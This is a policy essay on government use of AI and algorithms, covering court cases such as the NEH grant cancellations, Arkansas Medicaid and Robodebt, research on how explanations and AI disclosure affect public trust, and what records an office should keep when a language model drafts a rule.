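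On the other hand, the record was far better than the ones human decision-makers usually leave. Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, remarks that such blunt evidence of discrimination is extremely rare in constitutional cases. If Fox and his colleague had sorted the grants by hand, they might have left only two lists. Because Fox used ChatGPT, each grant had a written reason next to it, though not necessarily a faithful one. Using a machine can therefore make a decision easier to review, if someone keeps the inputs and outputs and a court can obtain them.

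The record also didn't have to be complete. The plaintiffs asked McMahon to penalise the government for losing messages that Fox, McDonald and others had sent on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. She assumed for the sake of argument that the government should have kept them, but refused, partly because the plaintiffs had not shown that the loss harmed their case.

### Correcting it

McDonald did spot some of ChatGPT's mistakes in time. On 1 April 2025, a day before Fox carried out most of the terminations, McDonald wrote to him that there was no justification for cancelling a grant when the "DEI Rationale" made clear that the project had no DEI component. In the same email he conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and his colleague, Nate Cavanaugh, rejected the recommendation. Although McDonald didn't know where the rationales came from, he understood enough to object, but his objection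 achieved nothing because he no longer controlled his own agency's grants.

Arkansas courts had the power to intervene, but their orders did not change the formula. Although patients won their case about a missing explanation, the state kept the formula for the time being. Judge Griffen barred the state from using the algorithm until it had properly adopted a rule. The state proposed an emergency rule, and legislators approved it the same week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). Griffen held the department in contempt of court for continuing to use the algorithm. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Justices overturn contempt of court order*, the state's Supreme Court overturned that finding five to two because it considered the emergency rule exactly what he had asked for.

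The dispute also showed that stopping an algorithm can be harmful when nothing is ready to replace it. When the state introduced the formula, it had taken away its nurses' discretion to award hours. Officials said that Griffen's orders and federal guidance together left them unable to enrol anyone new or regularly assess the 8,800 people already in the programme. They soon had 870 unprocessed applications and 1,360 people due for an annual assessment, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. A record of how the nurses used to decide might have helped the state return to the old method, but the state would also have needed enough nurses.

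The Houston school district settled, agreeing to restrict its use of value-added scores, set up a panel with teachers to discuss how it appraised them, and pay $237,000 towards the union's legal costs, according to the AFT, the national teachers' union. The settlement does more to protect teachers from future scores than to help anyone who had already lost a job because of a past one.

### When officials already know

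Robodebt is the hardest case of bad oversight to blame on missing records, because its central rule was simple. The government took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. Averaging would make it look as if she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she had truthfully reported earning nothing. The government would then ask her to repay benefits she had been entitled to, unless she could prove what she had earned and when.

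People could spot this flaw without technical documentation. Government lawyers had warned in writing before the scheme began that averaging income like this might not be lawful, as the Royal Commission into Robodebt described in its 2023 report. Officials could see the rule, check it by hand and name the people responsible for it, but they went ahead anyway, and the scheme ran for years.

The other cases show the same thing on a smaller scale. McDonald's objection was also in writing. After Arkansas gave up its first algorithm, it adopted a simpler system that found 30% of the people in the programme ineligible for any care, and for many of them the cuts took effect before they could appeal. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the advocates who fought the first algorithm, claims they told the state more than 20 times that this was illegal. That is one side's version, but it's hard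 to believe that the state's main problem was a lack of information.

The Robodebt warnings stayed inside the government, where the people who had them also wanted the scheme to go ahead. If the woman in the example had known about the lawyers' advice, she could have used it to contest her debt. Robodebt therefore shows that a record is not enough when only the scheme's supporters can read it, but not what would have happened if its victims could have read it too.

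The other is that these four cases are well known because they went badly enough to end in court or in a public inquiry. If an official reads a record, finds a mistake and fixes it right away, there is no lawsuit or report. A collection of scandals can show how oversight fails but not how often a record prevents failure, so it will make records look less useful than they are.

### Would a better record have changed the outcome?

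A better record would probably have helped most where someone had the power to change a decision and wanted to get it right but lacked the information. The four cases fit that description to very different degrees.

It hardly fits Robodebt. More internal government paperwork would only have helped the Royal Commission assign blame. Publishing the legal advice might have shortened the scheme, since people with debts and their lawyers had good reason to use it.

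A better record would not have saved the NEH grants. McDonald testified that the aim was "a clean slate", and only about 40 of the grants awarded under President Biden survived. DOGE listed roughly 1,477 grants for cancellation. McMahon counted 1,057 that it ended because of a supposed link to DEI, so it apparently cancelled some 400 others without relying on such a link. Even if ChatGPT had answered every question sensibly, DOGE might still have cancelled many of the projects that the chatbot wrongly flagged. The government could have shortened the case by several months by handing over the full record at the start. The record was useful mainly because it showed who had made the decisions and on what grounds.

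In Arkansas, a better record would probably have ended the harm sooner. If the state had given clear public notice in 2015, patients and their lawyers could have objected before the first cuts. More people could also have challenged their own cuts if the state had explained each one properly. A hearing officer did overturn the cut for one patient, a man named Ledgerwood, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*. But the state passed its emergency rule quickly, which suggests that it would have adopted the formula whatever the public said.

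Houston is the case where a record would most likely have prevented harm. Under Texas law, a teacher facing dismissal had a right to hear the evidence against her in enough detail to show that it was mistaken. If she had been able to check her score, she could have exposed a data-entry error before she lost her job. The number of teachers this would have saved is unknown. *Audrey Amrein-Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM* (Ravitch, 2017), a blog post by a critic of these scores, puts the number of teachers dismissed because of them at 221 in a single year, but does not establish how many of those scores were miscalculated. If a score was calculated correctly but was a poor measure of teaching, checking the arithmetic would not have helped the teacher.

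## Does the public trust a machine-made rule or decision more when it is explained?

People usually trust an automated decision more when they are given an explanation, even one that contains little. In one small experiment, an almost empty explanation raised trust about as much as a detailed one. Telling people that AI did some of the work tends to lower their trust. There is therefore decent evidence that explanations raise trust, but weaker evidence that openness in general does. Few of the experiments can show whether people's trust was warranted.

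### Explaining a government decision

Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, tested two kinds of openness. An algorithm is accessible if outsiders can obtain and inspect it, and explainable if people can learn why it produced a certain result. He tested both in a scenario where a visa application was refused, which leaves officials little discretion, and one where someone was suspected of welfare fraud, which leaves them a lot. Explanation raised trust more than access did, and it raised trust in the human official as well as in the algorithm. The effects differed between the scenarios, so an agency can't assume that an explanation that reassures visa applicants will also reassure people on benefits.

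Grimmelikhuijsen concludes that access alone won't win people's trust. But a survey experiment may understate the benefit of access, because access helps mainly when journalists and advocates find faults and press for repairs, which respondents don't see.

Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"*, repeated the experiment in China. Explanation again raised trust, but this time access did too. Openness had a larger effect where officials had more discretion.

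For *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025), Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues built a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use to give people recommendations. In the first of two experiments, with 717 people, they explained the procedure, the rationale for the recommendation, or both. All three explanations raised trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. In the second, with 1,005 people, they tested specific instructions for getting the outcome a person wanted, and concluded that explanation in any form increases trust. They suggest that people may be responding to the government's effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains. That effort reasonably earns an agency some credit, but an agency with a bad rule can make the same effort.

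Grimmelikhuijsen was also one of the police researchers, so the Dutch results are not fully independent of each other. All these experiments concern decisions or recommendations in single cases, so they are weak evidence about explanations of rules, such as why a fraud model should factor in whether a claimant is a lodger.

### How more detail can lower trust

Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, ran an experiment in a real online course where learners needed good grades to earn a certificate. Learners graded each other's essays, and an algorithm adjusted the grades to allow for harsh, lenient and inaccurate graders. Each of the 103 learners also graded their own essay, and Kizilcec counted their expectations as violated if they gave themselves over two points more than they received.

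He randomly varied how much they saw, then asked how fair and accurate the grading was, how far they trusted their peers to grade fairly, and how well they understood the process. He averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6:

| What learners saw | Grade lower than expected | Grade about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| The grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| The grade and a description of how the algorithm adjusted it | 3.72 | 3.70 |
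| The same, plus the raw grades from peers and each adjustment | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Among learners who saw only the grade, those who were disappointed by it trusted the system much less than the others. Adding the description eliminated that difference, but adding the raw grades brought it back. Kizilcec suggests that the extra figures either confused people or drew their attention back to the disappointing result. Among learners who got roughly the grade they expected, the amount of information did not reliably affect trust.

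The experiment was small, with about 17 people on average for each number in the table. Learners also read in the description that the algorithm corrected for bias, and Kizilcec thinks this reassurance may have been necessary for the good result.

He also had no measure of whether any particular grade was right. Suppose a learner sees that her peers gave her 8, 8 and 9 and that the algorithm turned this into a 6. She has a good reason to trust the algorithm less, which she could not have found in a description of the algorithm alone. People who saw everything might therefore have trusted the algorithm less because they were confused, or because they checked its work and disliked what they found. A record detailed enough for people to catch errors will sometimes rightly lower trust.

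### Explanations with nothing in them

In an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues, a person asked people at a library's copying machine to let her go ahead of them. When the favour was small, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, and 94% agreed if she said she was in a rush. Nearly as many, 93%, agreed if her only reason was that she had to make copies, which is true of anyone using the machine.

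*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) looked for the same effect with software. Thirty people planned a day's meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight, using an app that recommended dishes. Ten got no explanations, ten got detailed ones about calories and nutrition, and ten got "placebic" explanations, which have the form of a reason but almost no content. For example, the app asked for the mother's age, weight and height "because the algorithm takes them into account".

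Only two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of the ten given placebic explanations and all ten given detailed ones. Eight of the people given placebic explanations felt they understood how the algorithm processed the data, compared with six of those given detailed ones. The explanations may also have changed behaviour. The app recommended a salad for lunch, although the mother liked salad least of all foods. Four people in each group given explanations chose the salad, while nobody in the group without explanations did.

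These numbers are only suggestive, because each group had just ten people, all Germans with a background in IT. The placebic explanations weren't quite empty, since one of them told people they would get the best result by following the recommendation. The detailed explanations didn't describe how a real algorithm worked, because the app was a mock-up without one. The study therefore compared detailed invented explanations with vague ones.

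Explanations do not always make people more likely to follow an AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, with help from an AI. Fewer participants followed the AI when they got "bogus" explanations, which were plausible but did not reflect how the AI reached its answer, than when they got none. Participants mostly relied on their own intuition, which may be easier with pop songs, about which most people have opinions, than with a benefits formula.

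*Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* reports that merely believing an explanation is available can give people a false sense that they understand an algorithm, which can lead them to rely on it without good reason. An agency could therefore make people feel better informed by linking to a long technical document that hardly anyone opens. Publishing the document might still be worthwhile for the few who open it, but the agency couldn't count people's feeling of being better informed as a benefit.

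### What it costs to admit using AI

An agency that explains how AI made a rule also discloses that AI made it. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, ran 13 experiments on how disclosing AI use affects trust. Participants judged people and organisations that used AI for work ranging from analysis to art, and consistently trusted those who disclosed it less than those who did not. Ober (2025), writing for the researchers' university in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that more than 5,000 people took part. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that he had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less.

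Trust fell even when people disclosed that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed the output. It fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, and even if the audience already knew about the AI. Trust fell less among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

According to Glessmer (2025), who summarises Schilke and Reimann's paper on her blog, students trusted a teacher who had used AI for grading less than one who had used a teaching assistant. This suggests that the distrust is not just a dislike of people handing over their work. Schilke and Reimann think the problem is legitimacy, since people expect a human to do certain work and using AI looks like a breach of that expectation.

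A follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), asked 130 Americans to imagine an acquaintance in human resources who used ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. Seventy-six had concerns. Some said the practice was unusual, and others accused her of taking the easy route or thought that relying on AI here could seem insincere. These answers are fairly weak evidence, because the questions themselves mentioned common practice and sincerity. ChatGPT also did the main coding of the answers, which the researchers then checked. A separate experiment more strongly supported the researchers' explanation that people first see AI use as unusual, which makes the user seem less committed and less authentic, and so lowers trust.

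If disclosing AI use lowers trust because AI use seems unusual, the effect should weaken as AI use becomes common. Schilke and Reimann write in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025) that they don't know whether this will happen.

Disclosing AI use still damages trust less than having someone else expose it. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, trust fell furthest when a third party revealed the AI use. *The disclosure dilemma* (Long, 2025) found something similar with public health messages, which are closer to government work than advertisements are. In an experiment with 1,500 people, readers told at the start that AI had written a message found it less credible and retained 17% less of the information, but the institution kept its credibility. Readers who learned about the AI only afterwards thought the source much less trustworthy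 and less open. Readers who weren't told did not suspect AI.

These results give officials an awkward incentive. Call the trust lost by disclosing D, the larger amount lost through exposure E, and the chance of exposure p. An official who says nothing loses p × E on average, so silence costs her less than disclosure whenever

p < D ÷ E

If exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure does, for example, an agency loses less trust on average by staying silent as long as its chance of getting caught is below one half. Deleting its prompts after a week lowers that chance. Schilke and Reimann suggest that organisations could use AI detectors to enforce mandatory disclosure, but Glessmer calls these detectors questionable. Prompts that agencies were required to keep would be better evidence.

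The lost trust is sometimes a prejudice that agencies should manage, but it can also be reasonable. Readers usually can't judge a long regulation for themselves, so they look at how much care went into it. It would be sensible to trust a transportation rule less after learning that the department's general counsel wanted "good enough."

### AI in lawmaking, and the official who signs

The Department of Transportation's plan for using Gemini leaves an official responsible for the final rule. Researchers could test whether naming the official affects public trust by showing people the same AI-drafted rule with and without the name. Nobody seems to have published that experiment yet, and the most closely related evidence conflicts.

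*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2020 German experiment by Starke and Lünich. Participants saw decisions made entirely by AI as illegitimate, and were more accepting when AI supported human decision-makers. This suggests that having a responsible official would help, although Schilke and Reimann found that a human check on the output did not prevent the loss of trust. Glessmer reports that they also found people trust a person who uses AI for a task even less than an AI that does it alone.

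Both results could be right, because the German participants judged a way of making decisions, while Schilke and Reimann's participants judged whoever had used the AI. People might therefore find a rule more acceptable when someone signs it, but trust the signer less.

*The rule of law or the rule of robots?* (Flanagan, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) reports the most encouraging result for AI assistance. In a nationally representative survey experiment in Kenya, people considered an AI law clerk's influence on a case no less legitimate than a human clerk's. The clerk's legal analysis informed the decision but did not settle it, so the judge had a good deal more to do than an official who signs a nearly finished draft.

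Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm?*, surveyed 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan about AI in parliament. They asked about "AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions" and "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians". People in both countries were cautious but preferred AI supporting politicians to AI replacing them, and the British were especially opposed to replacement. People who trusted the government were more accepting of both uses.

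The wording of the two questions probably widens the gap, because it's hard to object to better decisions and robots sound worse than software. Neither question covers a case like Porto Alegre's ChatGPT-written ordinance.

In 11 of the 28 countries covered by the public relations firm Edelman's annual survey, more people distrust the government than trust it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Governments are using AI to draft legislation*. That figure measures trust in governments in general, so it doesn't show how people feel about governments' use of AI.

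National averages can also hide the views of those most affected. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research on AI in welfare decisions. People who didn't receive benefits overestimated how much recipients trusted AI, even when researchers rewarded accurate guesses. A hypothetical right of appeal raised trust only slightly and did not overcome recipients' basic opposition. An agency that consulted the general public about its new fraud model could find much more support than it would among claimants.

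Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, gives one reason caution about AI-written rules may be justified. He and his colleagues gave four language models three moral dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. In two of them, Claude's answers leaned strongly against intervening, while the other three models' answers leaned towards it. Developers don't fully disclose how they produce such leanings, so an official who signs a model's draft may not know which values shaped it. Engel worries less about invented facts, because he expects human supervisors to spot them. The false citations in Alaska and Tromsø suggest that he is too optimistic, but he is probably right that a slanted value judgment is harder to notice.

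Engel also describes a laboratory experiment that bears on whether people care about fair procedure or just about getting their way. Participants earned money and paid 30% of it in tax, which went to charitable causes. They could pay a little to have a say in which causes received it, and they paid more when they would have more influence. Most of them also believed, correctly, that other participants would choose causes they found acceptable. Engel concluded that they wanted influence mainly to send the money where they wanted, rather than for the sake of participating. If people judge AI-written rules similarly, explaining how an agency made a rule will do little for those who dislike how it affects them.

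### Measuring trust in the right rules

Suppose an agency has two rules for picking out suspicious claims. One is right nine times in ten and the other six times in ten. Without explanations, people rate their trust in the good rule at 4 out of 7 and in the bad one at 3.5. With explanations, they give 5 and 4.5. The agency could announce that explanations raised trust by a full point, but people are no better than before at telling the rules apart:

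gain in discernment = (trust in good rule − trust in bad rule, with explanations) − (trust in good rule − trust in bad rule, without)

= (5 − 4.5) − (4 − 3.5) = 0

If explanations make people trust every rule more, they will discourage complaints from those whose claims a bad rule gets wrong. Those complaints are one of the few ways the agency would learn that the rule is bad. This is a problem even if most of the agency's rules are good and people were too suspicious of them before, so that more trust could make their views more accurate on average.

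An experiment on warranted trust needs both good and bad rules, and a group that gets an empty explanation. Eiband and colleagues recommend including such a group because otherwise researchers can't separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of hearing any reason at all. Some explanations of the bad rule should be faithful and others flattering, since an agency can choose which to publish. Researchers should also observe what people do, such as whether they appeal when the rule has got their case wrong, because someone can score high on a trust questionnaire and still appeal.

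Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust*, studied how trust is affected by a model's accuracy and by how truthfully explanations describe the model. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, had people use software that classified images, then compared their estimates of its accuracy with the accuracy they had seen. The quality of the explanations changed the estimates regardless of how accurate the software had been. When the explanations made little sense to people, they significantly underestimated the software's accuracy. Explanations can therefore lead people to trust a system less or more than its accuracy warrants.

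Disclosing that AI generated a news story can make readers more suspicious without helping them tell true stories from false ones. Darden School of Business' *AI disclosure dilemma* describes two experiments on news stories, with more than 4,000 participants. The label "AI-generated" lowered trust by 7 to 14 percentage points, whether the story was true or false.

The Dutch and Chinese experiments on government decisions varied what people learned about a decision, but not its quality. They are good evidence that explanations raise trust, but they did not test whether explanations help people trust the right rules. Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues had already built a mock police system, so repeating their experiment with a version that gives half the participants bad advice would take little extra work.

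## What should be written down when an AI system drafts a rule?

Explanations can raise people's trust in a bad rule as well as a good one, so someone must also be able to check the rule itself. An office that uses AI to draft a rule should keep enough records for an outsider to trace where each part came from, test it, and find out who chose it. Most of this information is easy to save during drafting, but some of it cannot be recovered later.

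### Eleven questions for a federal agency

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees the US federal workforce, received 40,500 comments on its proposed rule that would make it easier to dismiss certain civil servants. In one of them, Governing for Impact, a US policy group, asked OPM a useful set of questions about AI.

Ascher's *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* lists the group's eleven questions. The group asked whether and how OPM had used AI on the rule, which product it had used and why, how it had bought the product, whether anyone had trained the product further for a special purpose, and what data it was trained on. The group requested the prompts and outputs, and asked how staff had used and checked the outputs. It also asked about data security and privacy, and about anyone outside the agency who had taken part.

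In the humanities grants case, honest answers to the same questions would have told the grantees about ChatGPT and DOGE from the start.

The questions don't cover why the agency wanted the rule, what other rules it considered, who approved this one and what changed afterwards. Governing for Impact had less need to ask about reasons because federal agencies must already publish their reasons for a regulation. A benefits office that writes an internal rule for its clerks may have no such duty, so its record should include this information too. Ascher also concedes that the law may not require agencies to disclose every use of AI.

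### Why a model card is not enough

The documents that AI companies publish about their products can't replace a record of how a particular rule was drafted. A model card describes a model's intended uses, test results and known limits. A datasheet does the same for a dataset, and a system card covers a whole product, including its safeguards. None of them describes a rule that somebody later made with the product, and neither does the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems. If the Department of Transportation drafted an aviation rule and a pipeline rule with the same version of Gemini, both rules would have the same model card, which wouldn't explain why either rule set the limits it did.

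*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) points out that these documents are also snapshots. People often compile them by hand when a company releases a model, whereas an office may reword its prompt every week. A model card is still worth keeping with the record. An overseer can use the model's training cutoff date, for example, to tell whether the model could have learned about a law passed last spring.

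AI companies often disclose incomplete information about their models. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score was 41, down 17 points from the year before, although the researchers had made several indicators harder to meet. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Google and OpenAI, which made the models used by the Department of Transportation and DOGE, got no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%.

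The index grades companies rather than individual model cards, so it is indirect evidence of how complete the cards are. It does suggest that an agency often couldn't answer Governing for Impact's question about training data. But an office can still save its own prompt and fill in most of a record without the supplier's help.

### An invented record

Suppose a state law provides winter heating grants for low-income households with "a member vulnerable to cold". The benefits office asks a language model to turn this into a rule that clerks can apply. After some editing, it adopts the following:

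*A household qualifies if its income last month was below $2,400 and at least one member is under 5 or over 64.*

The office, the law and all the figures are invented. Its record might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What an overseer can ask |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and legal basis | To define "low-income" and "vulnerable to cold" in the heating grant law, so that clerks decide alike | Did the office have the power to make this rule, and does the rule serve its purpose? |
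| Model and version | Supplier, exact version, settings and date of use | Which system wrote the draft, and can anyone still test it? |
| Instructions | Full prompt, including "a clerk must be able to apply it in five minutes" | Did the office ask for something that skewed the rule? |
| Sources supplied | The law and the staff manual, except one scanned chapter that the software couldn't read | What information did the model lack? |
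| Raw outputs | All ten drafts, unedited | Which words came from the model? |
| Alternatives rejected | Averaging income over three months; rejected because staff have always used last month's payslip | Did anyone consider a better rule? |
| Human changes | R. Hale, policy officer, changed "under 4" to "under 5", the age in the manual | Who made each choice, and why? |
| Tests | 300 random past cases, no errors; cases, correct answers and test program attached | How often might the rule be wrong, and for whom? |
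| Approval | Director's name, the date, and a list of what she read | Who is responsible, and what did she know? |
| Later revisions | None yet | Which version applied to a particular claim? |

The entry on sources is the best clue to a serious fault in the rule. The missing chapter lists medical conditions that cold makes worse, such as sickle cell disease. A 40-year-old with the disease who lives alone on a low income should qualify but doesn't. Someone who read only the rule could easily miss this, because the rule looks complete.

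The entry on human changes becomes more useful over many rules. If staff approve twenty drafts in a row unchanged, the drafts may be excellent, or nobody may be reading them. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a similar problem at a clinic where an AI system drafts doctors' notes and patients' follow-up care starts to get worse. To investigate, the clinic would need to know how often doctors had accepted drafts nearly unchanged.

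A full record is worth the effort when a model's output could change who gets a grant, but it would be excessive when an official only asked the model to correct her punctuation. The 300 test cases would contain people's incomes and illnesses, so the office should let auditors see them but keep them out of any public version.

### What goes wrong when models draft benefits rules

Some of the best evidence on these errors comes from Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, a March 2025 report by researchers at Georgetown University, including its Beeck Center. They tested how well language models could turn the rules of two US benefits programmes, SNAP (which helps people buy food) and Medicaid, into summaries, structured rules and software. They mostly used GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

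In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-4o a list of SNAP rules for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas and asked it to fill in the values. Without the states' policy manuals, it got every income and asset limit wrong. When software searched the manuals and added relevant passages to the prompt, the model got almost all the values right. One exception was Georgia's certification period, which is how long the state approves a household for benefits. The passage about it was missing from the document collection, and the model gave a wrong answer instead of leaving the value blank.

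With this kind of search, the model sees only the passages that the software picks out, which may be a few pages from a manual of more than a thousand. Writing "staff manual" under "sources supplied" is therefore not enough. An office should save the passages themselves and note any documents that it left out or that the software couldn't read.

In another experiment, GPT-4o answered questions about the manuals. Two researchers who were not experts on the states' policies scored its 228 answers from 1 to 5. On SNAP in Georgia, the answers averaged 4.26 for accuracy but only 1.74 for completeness. Omissions are harder to notice than false statements, because the reviewer has to know what should have been there. Some answers were also wrong. When asked who could get SNAP in Georgia, the model listed being aged 53 to 59 and already receiving SNAP among the criteria. It had apparently mistaken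 the conditions of a work programme for those of SNAP.

The researchers also had GPT-4o write a program to decide whether a SNAP applicant in Georgia must register for work. In one version, the model summarised the policy, outlined the logic and then wrote the code, but the finished program didn't run. The summary said that people aged 51 to 59 had to register but left out the exemptions for those who are medically unfit or care for a child under six, which would have made the rule too strict. The outline exempted all carers without checking whom they cared for, which would have made it too lenient.

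Going straight from the policy to the code with detailed instructions worked better than first producing a summary and an outline. But when the direct approach failed, the researchers found it hard to tell whether the model had misread the policy or made a programming mistake. With the staged approach, they could look for the error in the summary and the outline. An office that works in stages should therefore save every intermediate draft.

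Newer models can handle simple rules very well. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), every frontier model tested on two isolated requirements for British citizenship judged all the cases correctly. GPT-5-nano, a smaller and cheaper model, got only 48.8% right on one of them, the English language requirement. A record that named only the supplier, not the exact model, would not show this difference.

On broader questions, even the best models make many mistakes. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) measures how well models help people navigate SNAP, and the highest score in October 2026 was 76.93%, for Claude Opus 5. Helping an applicant differs from drafting a rule, but both depend on understanding the same policies. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), which describes a system for translating policies into machine-readable rules, warns that models can produce rules that are plausible but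 incorrect. A careful reader can miss the errors in such rules, so offices also need to test them.

### What 300 clean tests prove

The invented office drew 300 cases at random from last year's 10,000 applications. Two senior caseworkers who hadn't helped to draft the rule decided the correct outcome of each, and the rule matched all 300. That is a good result, but it doesn't show that the rule is never wrong. If the rule gets a share p of all cases wrong, the chance of finding no errors among 300 random cases is

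(1 − p)^300

When p is 1%, this comes to about 0.05. A rule that was wrong once in every hundred cases would therefore still pass the test about one time in twenty. For that reason, statisticians would say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 1%. The shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of clean cases:

3 ÷ 300 = 1%

With 10,000 applications a year, the office could still be making up to about 100 wrong decisions a year. It would need 3,000 cases without an error to bring the upper limit on the error rate down to 0.1%. The limit is much higher for small groups. If only 30 of the 300 applicants were lodgers, the rule could be wrong for almost 10% of lodgers.

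For example, suppose one applicant in 200 qualifies only because of one of the missing medical conditions. The rule would wrongly refuse about 50 people a year, but a random sample of 300 applicants has about a 22% chance of including none of them. An overseer who noticed the missing chapter could pick 20 applicants with medical conditions, and the rule would fail at once. The office should record hand-picked tests like these separately, because they don't measure the overall error rate.

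The calculation also assumes that the cases resemble future ones, that the model didn't see them while drafting, and that the outcomes labeled correct are correct. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, checked nine public test sets used to evaluate systems that apply written rules. In one set of 300 tax problems, the program that produced the official answers had ignored an instruction to enter zero instead of a negative number. Correcting this one mistake changed 27 of the answers.

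Xiao and Cai also found a tax program that reached the right exemption total by counting the taxpayer's dependent father twice and the taxpayer not at all. Each person was worth $2,000, so the total was still $4,000. The same program would give a wrong total for a taxpayer with no dependents. In another test set, the marking software deleted decimal points, so it read an answer of $259,487.13 as nearly $26 million. When Xiao and Cai fixed the software, the share of answers it accepted rose by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models. The office should therefore keep the cases, the answers and the program that compared them, not just an entry that reads "300 out of 300".

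Who decided the correct outcomes also matters. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, warns that a rule can score well merely because it rests on the same reading of the law as the marker's. Bae wrote a rule for deciding which South Korean companies count as small or medium-sized, and compared it with 10,901 yearly reports in which listed companies stated their own status. At first, the rule agreed with 83% to 86% of the reports. Adding one transitional provision, which let some companies keep their old status until March 2018, raised this to between 89% and 90%. That provision is not in the main text of the law, so an office that supplied a model with only the main text would have left it out.

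Language models also wrote versions of the rule. For three of the four models, supplying the right provisions seemed to help less when Bae measured the results against the companies' reports than against Bae's own reading. This part of the study was exploratory, and Bae says the design explains some of the difference.

Past decisions, which Bae's approach suggests using to check a new rule, can be wrong. If the heating grant office had refused people with sickle cell disease for years, a rule that continued the refusals would match its files perfectly. The two caseworkers therefore had to go back to the law and the manual, including the chapter the model was not given.

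### Approval and later changes

Ojewale and colleagues propose an "audit trail", a dated log that connects technical changes with the people who authorised them. It records approvals, the reasons for them, and waivers that allowed a project to continue without meeting a requirement. They write that in many organisations this information is scattered across emails, configuration files and software logs.

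In the heating grant example, the list of what the director read is the most important part of the approval entry, because a signature alone would not show whether she had seen the note about the unreadable chapter. If she had, she accepted the gap and should have to say why. If she hadn't, her staff didn't tell her, and the office needs to change how it prepares rules for approval.

Suppose the office discovers the problem in February and adds medical conditions to the rule. The entry on later revisions should include the old wording, the new wording, the reason and the exact date of the change. The office could then look up everyone it refused under the old version and reconsider their claims.

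### When the same prompt gives a different rule

A language model's answers depend partly on chance. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), Ascher suggests that officials ask a model the same question more than once, since differences between the answers can reveal uncertainty that a single answer would not show. He also thinks reviewers should see the prompts, so they can notice when a question steered the model towards a particular conclusion.

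In the invented office, seven of the ten drafts counted last month's income and three used a three-month average. A seasonal worker might have earned $3,000 last month and $900 in each of the two months before. She gets nothing under the adopted rule, which counts only last month's income. With the three-month average, her income is $1,600 and she qualifies if she has a small child. Without a record of the other drafts, nobody would know that the model had produced a version that could have helped her.

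Agreement between drafts is weaker evidence than it looks. All ten left out medical conditions because they lacked the same chapter. An official could also keep rerunning the prompt until she got the rule she wanted, then save only that draft. The office should therefore record every run, including those it discards.

Users can't always remove the randomness from a model's output. *Confidently Wrong* set it to the minimum for Claude models but couldn't for GPT-5 models, which don't offer users that setting. Entering the same prompt again may not reproduce a draft, so the office has to save the draft itself.

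### When the supplier changes the model

Digital Government Hub warns that the prompts in its report may now produce different answers because suppliers keep updating their models. Readers can still check the report's conclusions, because the researchers published the original answers and scores with the prompts. An office can likewise publish its drafts and tests with its prompts.

If a model only drafted the rule, the rule stays the same when the model changes. Clerks will still apply the $2,400 limit after the supplier withdraws the model that wrote it. But the office will no longer be able to test whether a different prompt would have produced a different draft. If it expects a dispute, it should run those tests while the model is still available.

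If a model applies a prompt to each new claim, however, an update to the model can change the rule. The office should therefore run its test cases on the new version before switching and record any outcomes that change. Its contract with the supplier should guarantee notice of updates and access to both versions for long enough to compare them. Some suppliers may refuse these terms to a small customer, and the office would then have to rerun its tests regularly to check for changes.

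### When a machine writes the record

An official with a deadline may ask the model that drafted the rule to also write the record. The model's record will probably read better than her own notes, but if she asks why the limit is $2,400, the model may give a sensible reason that had nothing to do with how it arrived at the number. Readers may also not realise that a model wrote an entry, as happened to McDonald in the humanities grants case, so every entry should name the person or system that wrote it.

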